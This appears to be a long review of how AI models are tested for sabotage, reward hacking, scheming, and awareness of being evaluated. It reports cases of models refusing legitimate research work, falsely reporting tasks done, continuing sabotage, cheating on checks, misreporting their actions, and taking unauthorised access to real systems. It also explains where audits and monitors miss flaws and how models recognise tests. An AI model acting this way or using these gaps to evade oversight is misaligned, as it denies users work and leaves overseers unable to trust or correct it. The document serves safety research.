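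When the assistants worked alone, they had a tool for reporting that the task was complete. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often used it without attempting the task. This looks like a false report, but it may have been another form of refusal, because the tool was also the obvious way to end the run. After two or three automatic reminders, the models sometimes did the work.

Outside the test, Sonnet 4.5 also declined to help the researchers format some text for the study, because it objected to research that uses deception or tests for dangerous abilities.

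In April 2026 AISI published an update, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*. It covers 297 scenarios and four newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, and pre-release versions of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. The researchers again found no spontaneous sabotage, and the two newest models almost never refused.

Even if the scenarios were a random sample of such research jobs, finding no sabotage in 297 of them would still be consistent with a sabotage rate of up to about 1%, by the rule of three. A model might also sabotage research only when it was confident of not being caught, and more scenarios of the same kind would not reveal that. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that seeing no failures in the company's own alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

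The update added a continuation test. A separate model wrote work histories in which an assistant had begun to sabotage a project, and the researchers cut these off at various points and gave them to the tested models as their own past work. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7. When the history included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its account of its work differed from its private reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and AISI does not know why.

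AISI acknowledges that these figures are weaker evidence about the models' own aims than the main test. Language models learn by continuing text, so a model may continue a pattern in its history without any tendency to start one. It would help to know how often the same models fail to correct honest mistakes in their history. If Mythos Preview also left 7% of those uncorrected, carelessness would be a better explanation than a tendency to sabotage. The test is still useful in practice because a model in a real laboratory could inherit work that another model had already begun to sabotage.

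### Chances to cheat

Confirmed sabotage is hard to find, but a form of cheating called reward hacking is common. An agent does this when it meets a task's measure of success without doing the task as intended, for example by editing the checks on a program instead of fixing the program. Testers give the agent an ordinary task, leave a shortcut open and count how often the agent takes it.

Gray Swan runs agents through 25 scenarios and reports the share of runs in which they cheat, averaged over the scenarios. According to Faisal, the scenarios span 11 environments, and the company repeats each variant five times. Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes tampering with a score, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. The table gives the December 2026 results for nine of the 20 models.

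| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom models is real, but the order of neighbouring models is less certain. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The average also doesn't show whether a model always cheats in a few scenarios or occasionally cheats in all of them. A cheating rate has to be read alongside the completion rate, because an agent that gives up on every task would have a cheating rate of zero.

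Measured rates of reward hacking depend heavily on the shortcuts that testers offer. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which gives agents chances to skip verification steps or infer answers from stray information, found rates between 0% and 13.9% across 13 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0%, which shows only that it did not take these particular shortcuts.

Testers also have to decide whether an agent cheated, which is as error-prone as judging jailbreaks. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this problem by building detectable shortcuts into a well-known set of programming tasks, so that a program can record when an agent uses one. The program counts only the planted shortcuts, so an agent that invents a new one could still appear honest.

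A stricter test limits the agent's authority. Testers give the agent a task, then block the easiest route with a rule, a missing permission or a protected file. A well-behaved agent looks for an allowed route and, if it finds none, stops and reports the problem. Running the same task with permission granted serves as a control, because it shows whether the agent would take the blocked route when allowed. Stating the rule explicitly also rules out the explanation that the agent didn't know about it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found that the cheating rate on cybersecurity tasks fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when models were told not to cheat and what counted as cheating. Some of the original cheating may therefore have come from unclear rules, but unclear rules don't easily explain the remaining 8.5%.

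Such tests can do real harm if the boundary is not simulated. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test with open internet access.

### Whom does the model serve?

A low cheating rate doesn't show why a model behaves well. AI companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually a program, scores the model's attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both kinds of model behave identically, so testers can't use ordinary scenarios to tell them apart.

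In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. To measure this, they have to change that belief and keep everything else the same.

The researchers didn't state the grader's preferences in the model's instructions, because the preferences they wanted to test were often implausible and the model might not have believed them. The model might also have recognised the test and given the answer it expected the testers to like. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and chose the user's side. A reward-seeking model could do the same, because it would expect testers to reward siding with users.

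The researchers therefore put the belief into the model by further training:

1. They write two sets of documents that resemble ordinary training text. In one, the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed.
2. They train one copy of the model on each set.
3. They give both copies exactly the same task and compare what they do.

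In one task, the model has made an explicit promise to a supervisor and can complete its work only by breaking that promise. The researchers tested two versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. The table gives the share of about 300 runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
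|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The documents always set the grader against the leadership, so the direction of the difference helps show which one the model served. A model that served the leadership would have broken its promise more often when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Both versions broke it less often. Under the other belief, the odds of a broken promise were about 2 times as high in the early version and about 68 times as high in the late one.

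Unlike a plain scenario, this design rules out the wording of the task as the cause of the difference between the two copies, because both read the same instructions. If the scenario hinted at a villainous role or contained conflicting orders, both copies saw the same hints and orders. The two sets of documents can also have side effects in common. The early version broke its promise less often after training on either set than it had before, perhaps because both sets discuss honesty at length. Such shared effects make the absolute rates hard to interpret, but they largely cancel out when the copies are compared.

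Another control rules out the possibility that the later version had just become more impressionable. The researchers also trained the models to believe claims about coding style, for instance that users prefer one way of writing a loop and the grader prefers another. Across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 increasingly followed the preference attributed to the grader. When the documents described conflicting preferences between two authorities other than the grader, the models' behaviour changed little during training.

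To check that the method detects what it should, Højmark and colleagues applied it to a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat. This version shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A model can therefore have a fair amount of this tendency without being specifically trained to cheat.

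The strength of the trend varied between tests, and the o3 versions were research snapshots that no customer used. A finished product also goes through safety training, which may weaken the tendency or only teach the model what safety graders reward. The method can't show whether a model seeks reward for its own sake or to protect some other goal. It also requires training copies of the model, which outside testers of commercial systems can rarely do.

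### From an act to an aim

A transcript that shows an agent disabling a monitoring program may not establish several other facts needed to conclude that the agent is trying to escape oversight.

An act counts as self-directed only if the agent really did it and knew what the program involved was for. AISI's false alarms show how easily a judge can mistake a clumsy decision for a hostile one. The act also doesn't count if someone in authority permitted it. In one well-known experiment, researchers told models to achieve their goal at all costs and that nothing else mattered, then gave them an opportunity to disable an oversight mechanism. A model that disabled it was arguably following instructions.

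The behaviour also has to depend on the aim. If the agent wants to escape oversight, it should disable the program less often when the program monitors someone else, or when a second monitor would catch it anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues looked for this dependence by comparing strategic features of a scenario, such as a threat of replacement, with non-strategic ones, such as the date, and found that the two groups explained rule-breaking about equally well. More capable models did not respond more to the strategic features overall, although there was some evidence that they were more sensitive to a conflict between their goals and people's.

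This result is evidence against the view that these models break rules when they calculate that it benefits them, but it doesn't show that they have no aims. An explicit goal in the instructions did change their behaviour, and a system can pursue an aim and still be easily distracted.

Finally, an aim should explain more than one act. Someone who wants to get home will take a bus if the train is cancelled. If an agent aims to escape oversight and can't disable the monitor, it should try other routes, such as moving its work elsewhere or misreporting it. If it only disables one kind of program in one kind of scenario, the researchers' own wording may have produced the behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues describe this as a rival explanation for many alarming results, since with enough effort someone can find an input that provokes almost any behaviour, and self-preservation may be no different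 from other behaviours in this respect.

A model's written reasoning can help answer these questions because it sometimes includes an explicit aim. But Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can act on a belief without writing it down, and that the reasoning often doesn't match the final action. The reasoning is therefore better used as a source of hypotheses, which testers can check by changing the scenario.

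### The chimpanzee objection

Summerfield and colleagues argue that researchers have often skipped these steps when studying scheming, in which an AI system would covertly and strategically pursue goals its makers did not intend. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and admirers took this for a newly invented phrase. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the right signs and that Nim mostly repeated signs until food arrived.

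One complaint is that anecdotes get retold without important context. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described how the model tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit and deceived him by posing as a blind person. Many people have retold the story as a sign of what AI might do by itself, but they rarely mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

Missing controls are another weakness. In one study of sandbagging, researchers instructed a model to answer certain questions wrongly, and it did. This shows that models can underperform, but it is equally good evidence that they follow instructions. In a study of chess, researchers defined hacking the game to include unexpected moves, which may just have been bad ones. Summerfield and colleagues accept the study's stronger finding, that OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of games.

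They also complain that researchers have no shared theory of what would count as scheming and use words such as "pretending" too freely. Watching an actor play a gangster convincingly reveals little about how he behaves at home, and the same may be true of watching a language model play the part it is given in a test scenario.

Researchers who study scheming could reply that a single case is enough for a warning, because they are looking for the worst that could happen. Summerfield and colleagues answer with an analogy to tennis. A player who wrongly calls one ball out may have made a mistake, and only a pattern of such calls would show that the player cheats. Both sides have a point, because they are defending different claims. One transcript can prove that a system is able to blackmail someone, but it can't establish how inclined the system is to do it.

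Another reply is that the possible harm is so great that weak evidence should be enough. Summerfield and colleagues respond that a scientist who adjusts the evidence to fit the stakes will be deceived and damage the field's credibility. They are right about how to describe the evidence, but a company can still take precautions on weak evidence, as long as it doesn't pretend the evidence is strong.

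A third reply is that a model able to scheme is dangerous whether or not it is inclined to. Summerfield and colleagues agree that a model without the inclination poses some risk, but they think the risk is much smaller because people can tell a compliant model what to do. That is less reassuring if the person giving the orders is careless or malicious. They also concede that AI models, unlike chimpanzees, improve every few months, so researchers sometimes have to publish before they have run every control.

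Later studies, some of them from the same institute, have addressed much of this criticism. Järviniemi and colleagues, who cite it as a reason for their approach, registered their plans in advance and randomly varied their scenarios' features. They also call the behaviour "unsanctioned" instead of "misaligned", because "misaligned" implies that the behaviour comes from the model's own values. Souly and colleagues removed one feature at a time and checked by hand the cases their judge flagged. Højmark and colleagues still write about what models believe, but they tie the word to a measurable change in behaviour.

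The field still lacks theory. Järviniemi and colleagues admit that their division between strategic and other features was a judgement call, and they want researchers to turn ideas about AI decision-making into claims that experiments can test. Public rankings have also changed less than research papers have. Gray Swan's benchmark measures how often agents cheat across a range of scenarios, which is clearly better than relying on anecdotes, but the headline rates don't show why the agents cheat.

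Controlled experiments can also find causes outside the individual model. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could see their teammates' submissions in a shared record. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too. This is doubtful evidence of self-directedness, because the label gave them some reason to think the cheat was allowed. But permission can't explain why most agents also copied a cheat marked as rejected when Vaid changed only the label.

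The effect carried over to a different problem with an empty record. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. Testing an agent alone could therefore greatly underestimate how often the same model would cheat in a team.

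## Behavioural audits: searching for unwanted behaviour

The experiments on shutdown, sabotage and cheating each tested for a behaviour that researchers already suspected. A behavioural audit searches more widely. One AI model puts another into various invented situations and follows up on anything odd, and a judge then scores the record of each conversation.

If a model gives a slightly evasive answer, a benchmark scores it and goes on to the next question, whereas an auditor can ask again or add pressure. An audit can therefore find behaviour that appears only after several exchanges. The disadvantage is that no two models face quite the same test. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out that in Petri, an open-source auditing tool, the auditor invents the data, the user's replies and the software around the model being tested, and does so differently in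 each run. This makes two runs of the same scenario hard to compare, and a researcher who changes one detail can't be sure that the others stayed the same.

### From an idea to a score

Before Petri, a researcher with a hunch about a model had to write a scenario's emails, documents and tools by hand, run the model and read the results. With Petri, she writes a short description of the scenario, called a seed instruction, and three AI models do most of the remaining work. The auditor runs the scenario, the target is the model she is testing, and the judge scores the result. *Petri Concepts*, from Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that now maintains the tool, explains how the three models work together.

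A researcher who wants to know whether a model admits to small failures in its work might write this seed instruction: "The target sends reminders for a village library, and a few of the emails fail. Find out whether it tells the librarian."

The auditor invents everything else. It makes up a librarian called Ruth, writes a system prompt for the library's assistant, and gives the target one tool for looking up overdue books and another for sending email. Neither tool exists, so the auditor writes a plausible result whenever the target uses one. The target sees only the system prompt, Ruth's messages, the tools and their results, and nobody tells it that this is an audit.

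Ruth asks for reminders to 40 borrowers. The target sends them, and the auditor returns an invented result showing 37 deliveries and three failures. When Ruth asks how it went, the target tells her about the three failures. A fixed test might record a pass and stop here, but the auditor can rewind the conversation to just before Ruth's question and try another approach. Only the auditor keeps a record of the discarded branch. This time Ruth thanks the target and writes that she is about to tell the committee that all 40 reminders have arrived. The target replies that it was a pleasure and doesn't mention the three failures.

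The judge reads both branches and scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on a list of dimensions, citing the messages that support each score. It might give a 6 for deceiving the user, a 3 for flattery and a 1 for awareness of being tested. It also scores the audit itself, for instance on whether the auditor ran a valid scenario and how realistic the setting was. Meridian Labs advises users to check the audit scores before trusting the others.

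Finally, the researcher reads the transcripts with the worst scores. In this transcript, she might notice that the auditor had described the three emails as "delayed". Delayed emails usually arrive, so the target had little reason to correct Ruth, and the researcher should rewrite the scenario. If the result had clearly shown that the addresses didn't exist, the target's silence would be a real finding.

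Rewinding makes Petri better at finding problems but worse at measuring how common they are. If the target misleads Ruth in 10% of branches, an auditor that tries six independent branches has a 47% chance (1 − 0.9⁶) of seeing it at least once. A bad score on the whole transcript therefore doesn't mean the target usually behaves this way.

### Comparing models with Petri

Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 and tried it on 14 models with 111 seed instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored as the least misaligned overall, slightly ahead of GPT-5. Newer models have since replaced both. Anthropic called the evaluation "both very provisional and extremely valuable" when it published the results.

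The more lasting result came from reading transcripts, which showed that some models, working as agents inside invented companies, found evidence of wrongdoing and tried to report it to outsiders without being asked. The researchers then changed one feature of the scenario at a time. Models reported less often when their instructions gave them less freedom to act, when the company's leaders weren't involved, and when the wrongdoing was less serious. But they sometimes tried to report a company for dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Anthropic took this as a sign that the models may have been following a familiar kind of story more than trying to prevent harm. If the test had included only serious wrongdoing, the same behaviour could easily have looked like good moral judgement.

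Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) added 70 seed instructions, for a total of 181, and compared a newer set of models. Two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, each ran every seed instruction once on every target, which gave 362 transcripts per target. Three judges from different developers scored each transcript, for 1,086 scores per target. Scoring a conversation three times doesn't show how the target would behave in a second conversation, so these scores are weaker evidence than scores from 1,086 separate conversations would be.

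Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall, and both rarely helped with misuse or deceived users. OpenAI's models were the least likely to take drastic actions nobody had requested. Grok 4 deceived users more than the other models. In the transcripts, it repeatedly took actions on its own initiative and then misrepresented them when the user asked.

Anthropic warns that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models with one another. Suppose a model misleads the user in half of the scenarios that give it a reason to, and never otherwise. The same model would mislead users in 5% of all scenarios if 10 out of 100 gave it a reason, and in 20% if 40 did. Even the ranking of two models can depend on the choice of scenarios, for example if one misleads people mostly about office work and the other mostly about their health.

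A change to the tool can also look like a change in the models. For version 2.0, Anthropic rewrote many scenarios to make them less obviously tests, partly by surrounding the opportunities for bad behaviour with routine material. Several models then took less unprompted initiative. The researchers read the transcripts and found that some models had probably just missed the opportunities. Anyone comparing scores from before and after the rewrite might have concluded that the models had become more restrained.

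### Measuring one behaviour with Bloom

Once an audit has found a behaviour, the next step is to find out how common it is. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, introduced a companion tool for this purpose. It works in four stages:

1. A model reads a description of the behaviour, along with any example transcripts, and works out what to measure and how it might show itself.
2. A model writes many detailed scenarios that could bring the behaviour out.
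3. A model plays the user and the tools in each scenario, without rewinding.
4. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour is present, and another model writes a report on the whole set.

To follow up on the library case, a researcher could use Bloom to test whether an assistant leaves out failures when it reports on finished work. Bloom might generate 100 scenarios about travel bookings, school timetables and so on. If 12 transcripts score 7 or higher, the elicitation rate is 12%. This figure is more meaningful than Petri's averages because every scenario tests the same behaviour, but it still comes from scenarios written to provoke that behaviour.

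The rate also depends on the model that plays the user. Gupta and colleagues tested a model with and without secret instructions to become steadily more peppy during a conversation. When GPT-5 played the user, the scores of the two versions differed by about one point out of ten, compared with about six points when other models played the user. The model that writes the scenarios matters too. For a test of political bias, GPT-5 wrote largely neutral questions, while Grok 4 wrote more Democratic-leaning ones than any other model did. Gupta and colleagues therefore ask researchers to publish Bloom's settings along with its results.

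The peppy model was one of ten with secret instructions to behave oddly. Bloom clearly separated nine of them from their ordinary versions. The exception was a model told to promote itself. The researchers read the transcripts and found that its ordinary version promoted itself about as often.

### Judges from the same family

A judge may favour models from its own developer, either because it recognises their style or because similar training gave it similar ideas of good behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. Mythos 5.1 was the first Claude model to do so since Opus 4.7.

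Petri 2.0 used judge models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to *Petri*, a summary of the tool, Anthropic used newer models from the same three companies for a later comparison that included Mythos Preview, and averaged the three judges' scores.

Averaging the judges' scores reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Suppose each judge rates models from its own family one point too favourably. With three judges, the average for a Claude, Gemini or GPT model is then a third of a point too favourable. These errors cancel out when the three families are compared with one another, but not when they are compared with Grok, which has no relative on the panel. This can't explain the pattern of concealment in Grok 4's transcripts, but it is a reason not to read much into small differences in scores. Averaging also doesn't correct any mistake that all three judges share.

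Researchers can also compare judges with people. Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand and had 11 models score them. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed best with the human ranking, with a correlation of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second, at 0.75. The researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably improved their results. Forty transcripts are also too few to settle which judge is best, but they do show that the leading judges rank transcripts much as people do.

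### When developers test themselves

While Anthropic ran Petri, it published rankings of its competitors using a tool it had designed. In May 2026, with version 3.0, Anthropic handed Petri over to Meridian Labs so that people would see its results as neutral. The new version separates the auditor from the target, so researchers can adjust each separately, and it works with Bloom.

Petri also has an add-on called Dish, which tests a model inside real coding software. In an ordinary Petri audit, the auditor writes the system prompt and invents the tools. Dish runs the target within Claude Code, Codex CLI or Gemini CLI, with the real prompt and tools of each (Meridian Labs, *Petri Dish*). This brings the audit closer to a test of the deployed system and should make it harder to recognise as a test. A related experiment in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*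 (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) found that real prompts, tools and code made audits look more like real use.

Developers can still train on Petri even though a neutral organisation hosts it. The seed instructions are public, and a model trained on them could score better without behaving better elsewhere. Anthropic says in its system card that, except where marked, its alignment tests don't share tools, prompts or detailed scenario designs with its training, but outsiders have to take this largely on trust.

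A developer can also fit a model to an audit without training on its scenarios. Anthropic tests successive versions of a model while it is still training them. If a company repeatedly audits a model and fixes what it finds, it will mostly remove the flaws that its audit can detect. The remaining flaws will increasingly be ones the audit misses, so an improving score becomes weaker evidence of good behaviour. A second audit, built by other people and kept from the developer until the model is finished, would help show whether this has happened.

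### Testing the auditors with planted flaws

When an audit finds nothing, the model may have no unwanted behaviour, or the auditor may have missed it. To measure how often auditors miss things, researchers need models whose flaws they already know. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models by planting 14 behaviours in the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, each in four different ways. The behaviours include flattering users, quietly arguing against AI regulation, and giving Anthropic's researchers only enthusiastic feedback while treating everyone else normally.

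The researchers planted each behaviour by training the model either on conversations that demonstrated it or on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to disclose the behaviour, using a weaker or a stronger method. Without this training, the models trained on documents disclosed it on about half of the test prompts, and the stronger method reduced that rate to about 2%.

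The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 investigations per set. It could always hold ordinary conversations, and most sets added one more tool. It ended each investigation by listing ten guesses, and it succeeded if another model judged that any of them matched the planted behaviour. The table shows the success rates for four of the 13 sets.

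| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation and results from Petri | 30.9% |
| Conversation and a method that alters the target's internal numbers to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Conversation and many varied texts for the target to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |

Even with the best tools, the auditor missed the flaw in 42% of investigations, despite having ten guesses and a guarantee that there was a flaw to find. Extra tools could also hinder the auditor. The honesty method sometimes made a model appear to have flaws it didn't have, and Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the auditor then wasted effort on false leads. In other cases the auditor saw the relevant evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion.

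Petri scored low mostly because of its scenarios. The researchers used the first version with its standard seed instructions, many of which give the target a chance to commit sabotage, but most of the planted flaws had nothing to do with sabotage. Petri was still good at finding some flaws. With its results, the auditor identified the models that defer too much to users in 41 of 64 investigations, up from 17 with conversation alone. For models with a planted concern for animal welfare, the number of correct identifications dropped from 60 to 37. Because an audit's findings depend on its scenarios, running two different audits can be more useful than running the same one twice.

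Repeating the same audit helps little with the best-hidden flaws because, as with repeated jailbreak attempts, the chance of success varies enormously from case to case. An auditor can detect a model that flatters everyone in almost any conversation. Through conversation alone, however, the auditor never identified some of the models that oppose AI regulation, because they behave normally unless the subject comes up. On one group of these models, a tool that describes the target's internal activity in words raised the success rate from 0% to 88%.

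How much should a clean audit reassure a developer? Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden flaw of this kind. Assume that the auditor finds such flaws 35.5% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls only to

(0.10 × 0.645) / (0.10 × 0.645 + 0.90) ≈ 6.7%

With the 58% auditor, it falls to about 4.5%. These detection rates may not carry over to flaws that arise by accident in ordinary training. How the researchers planted a flaw greatly affected how easy it was to find. The best tool succeeded 86.6% of the time on document-trained models with weaker training against confession, but it gave little advantage on conversation-trained models with stronger training of this kind.

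### Finding problems or certifying safety

Defenders of audits can accept most of these limits and reply that audits are meant to find problems and compare versions, not to certify that a model is safe. When Anthropic released Petri, it argued that progress is hard on problems nobody can measure, and that even coarse scores help researchers decide what to work on.

Audits are most convincing when they compare model versions, because a developer can keep the scenarios, the auditor and the judge the same. The September system card compares Mythos 5.1 with two earlier models in this way.

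| Behaviour of Mythos 5.1 | Compared with Opus 5 | Compared with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned behaviour overall | Slightly worse | Better |
| Trying to reach outside its sandbox | About as often | Less often |
| Willingness to bypass human approval | Slightly greater | Less |
| Ignoring explicit constraints | Less often | Less often |
| Falsely claiming to have finished a task | Less often | Less often |

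The scores on separate dimensions are more useful here than the overall score, because a company that wants an agent to respect its rules might prefer Mythos 5.1 to Opus 5 even though Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse overall. Anthropic also found that Fable 5.1, the version for the general public, behaved slightly worse with its filters than the model did without them, because the filters pass some requests to older models, which answered a few that the newer model would have refused.

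Audits have missed serious problems, however. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that its models had gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during four cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the setup left them connected to the internet. Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real.

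Anthropic then built simulations of the incidents. In one, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. This fits the defenders' account well, since the new scenario revealed a difference between versions and gave the company something to improve. But no one thought to write the scenario until after an outsider had been harmed.

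The defenders' reply is also incomplete, because developers do use audits as part of the argument that their models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that severe, pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, given the company's alignment assessment. That assessment draws on several kinds of evidence, including the behavioural audit.

The inference is reasonable for pervasive misalignment. Anthropic's internal audit puts each model through 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, according to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the method. If a model misbehaved in one session in 100, independently each time, it would almost certainly misbehave at least once, and the audit would catch it if the judge recognised the behaviour. The model must also behave as it would in real use. This is doubtful, because awareness of being tested affected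 what Mythos 5.2 did in 43% of audit transcripts, according to an Anthropic figure discussed in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

The inference is much weaker for rarer behaviour. A model that misbehaved in one session in 10,000 would have a 79% chance of not misbehaving in any of the 2,300 sessions. Anthropic accepts that no feasible number of sessions could measure some rare behaviours well, and its system card lists teams of agents and very long tasks among the situations that the audit barely covers. In its risk report, the company treats misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances as a separate problem, and acknowledges that some forms may be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects.

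## Whether behaviour in a test carries over to real use

Audits, benchmarks and red-team exercises all put a model in an artificial situation, and the model may detect this. Evaluation awareness is a system's ability to tell a test from real use, whether or not its output mentions the difference.

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes an example in which Mythos 5 found a prescription for ten times the normal dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. A machine was about to dispense it with no pharmacist on duty. In its written reasoning, the model called this "a classic agentic safety test" and considered what the correct behaviour might be. It decided to raise the alarm but not to intervene.

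The transcript shows that the model recognised the test and said so, but not that this changed what it did. A model that believed the prescription was real might also have raised the alarm. The test result is misleading only if recognising the test changed the model's behaviour. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and it can also mention the test without acting any differently.

### How recognition distorts a result

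Suppose a model takes a share *t* of test situations for tests, and also takes a share *u* of real situations for tests. It misbehaves at rate *a* when it takes a situation for a test and at rate *b* when it takes it for real. If the situations are otherwise alike,

rate in tests − rate in real use = (*t* − *u*) × (*a* − *b*)

For example, a model might classify 80% of tests and 20% of real situations as tests. If it misbehaved in 2% of the situations it classified as tests and 10% of the others, it would misbehave in 3.6% of tests but 8.4% of real situations. If it classified 80% of real situations as tests too, both rates would be 3.6% and the test would be accurate. The test would also be accurate if the model's behaviour didn't depend on this classification.

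Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Abdelnabi and Salem note in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* that models may comply more readily with harmful requests when there seem to be no real consequences. Anthropic saw this in a version of Mythos 5 without refusal training, which justified helping with a dangerous biology task partly by saying that it was in a test. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) suggests that models also sometimes misbehave to go along with what researchers seem to expect.

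When Anthropic examined the internal activity of an early version of Mythos 5.1, it found that the model sometimes privately treated a situation as a test and behaved well. In other cases, the model treated the situation as fake and took an unauthorised action anyway.

### Asking models to spot the tests

The simplest way to measure how well models recognise tests is to show them transcripts and ask which ones are tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models, using 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. Each model answered up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether it came from a benchmark or from a product in use. The model's score for the transcript was the share of its answers that pointed to a test. The researchers chose the questions separately for each model, because questions that work well for one model can be almost useless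 for another.

They then calculated how often a random test transcript scored higher than a random real one. This measure, called AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect recognition. Results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company did best. All three companies have since released newer models, which are probably better still.

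AUROC compares transcripts from tests with those from real use because a question that mentions tests may lead a model to label any transcript a test. In a related experiment, six models labelled real coding sessions as tests about half the time. A high rate of suspicion in tests is therefore hard to interpret without the rate in real use, which is why the formula above contains *t* − *u*.

The choice of real transcripts also affects the result. All six judge models rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as more lifelike than those with other models. A study that mixes transcripts from several models can therefore rank the judges wrongly.

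Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on how well models notice tests unprompted, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one while working on a task. This assumes that models answer honestly, which the researchers say nobody has tested.

*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* reports that models still put the chance of a test at 15% to 55% when their instructions said that they were in real use. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to produce a marker in response to signs of a test. The marker almost disappeared when the instructions said that the situation was not a test, but declined much less when the instructions said that the model was deployed. The two statements differ because a company can also test a system that is already in use.

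### Counting remarks about testing

Testers can also count how often a model mentions, unprompted, that it might be in a test. The count is most useful when compared with the rate in real use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the model's developer, found that such remarks were about as common in most of the safety tests as in real use, but not in the jailbreak test. The report adds that the absence of such remarks is not evidence that a model is unaware it is being tested.

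*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared six open-weight models' remarks about being tested with their internal activity. Each model answered 1,000 prompts from MASK, a test of honesty, three times. For every model, at least 93.9% of answers showed no sign of awareness of being tested, and at most about 0.2% contained a clear remark about it.

The researchers used 16 pairs of short prompts. In each pair, one prompt said that the model was talking to a real user and the other said that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the difference in the model's internal activations across the pairs to get a direction from "real" to "test". At the best-performing layer of every model, positions along this direction separated MASK prompts from real chat messages with an AUROC above 0.7.

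The models therefore seem to detect differences that rarely come up in their responses. But MASK prompts also differ from ordinary chat in subject and style, and the internal measure may partly reflect that. This measure hardly predicted which prompts would lead to remarks, with a correlation below 0.19 in every model. Remarks did become more common when the researchers pushed some models' internal activity towards "test", so the direction is at least partly related to testing.

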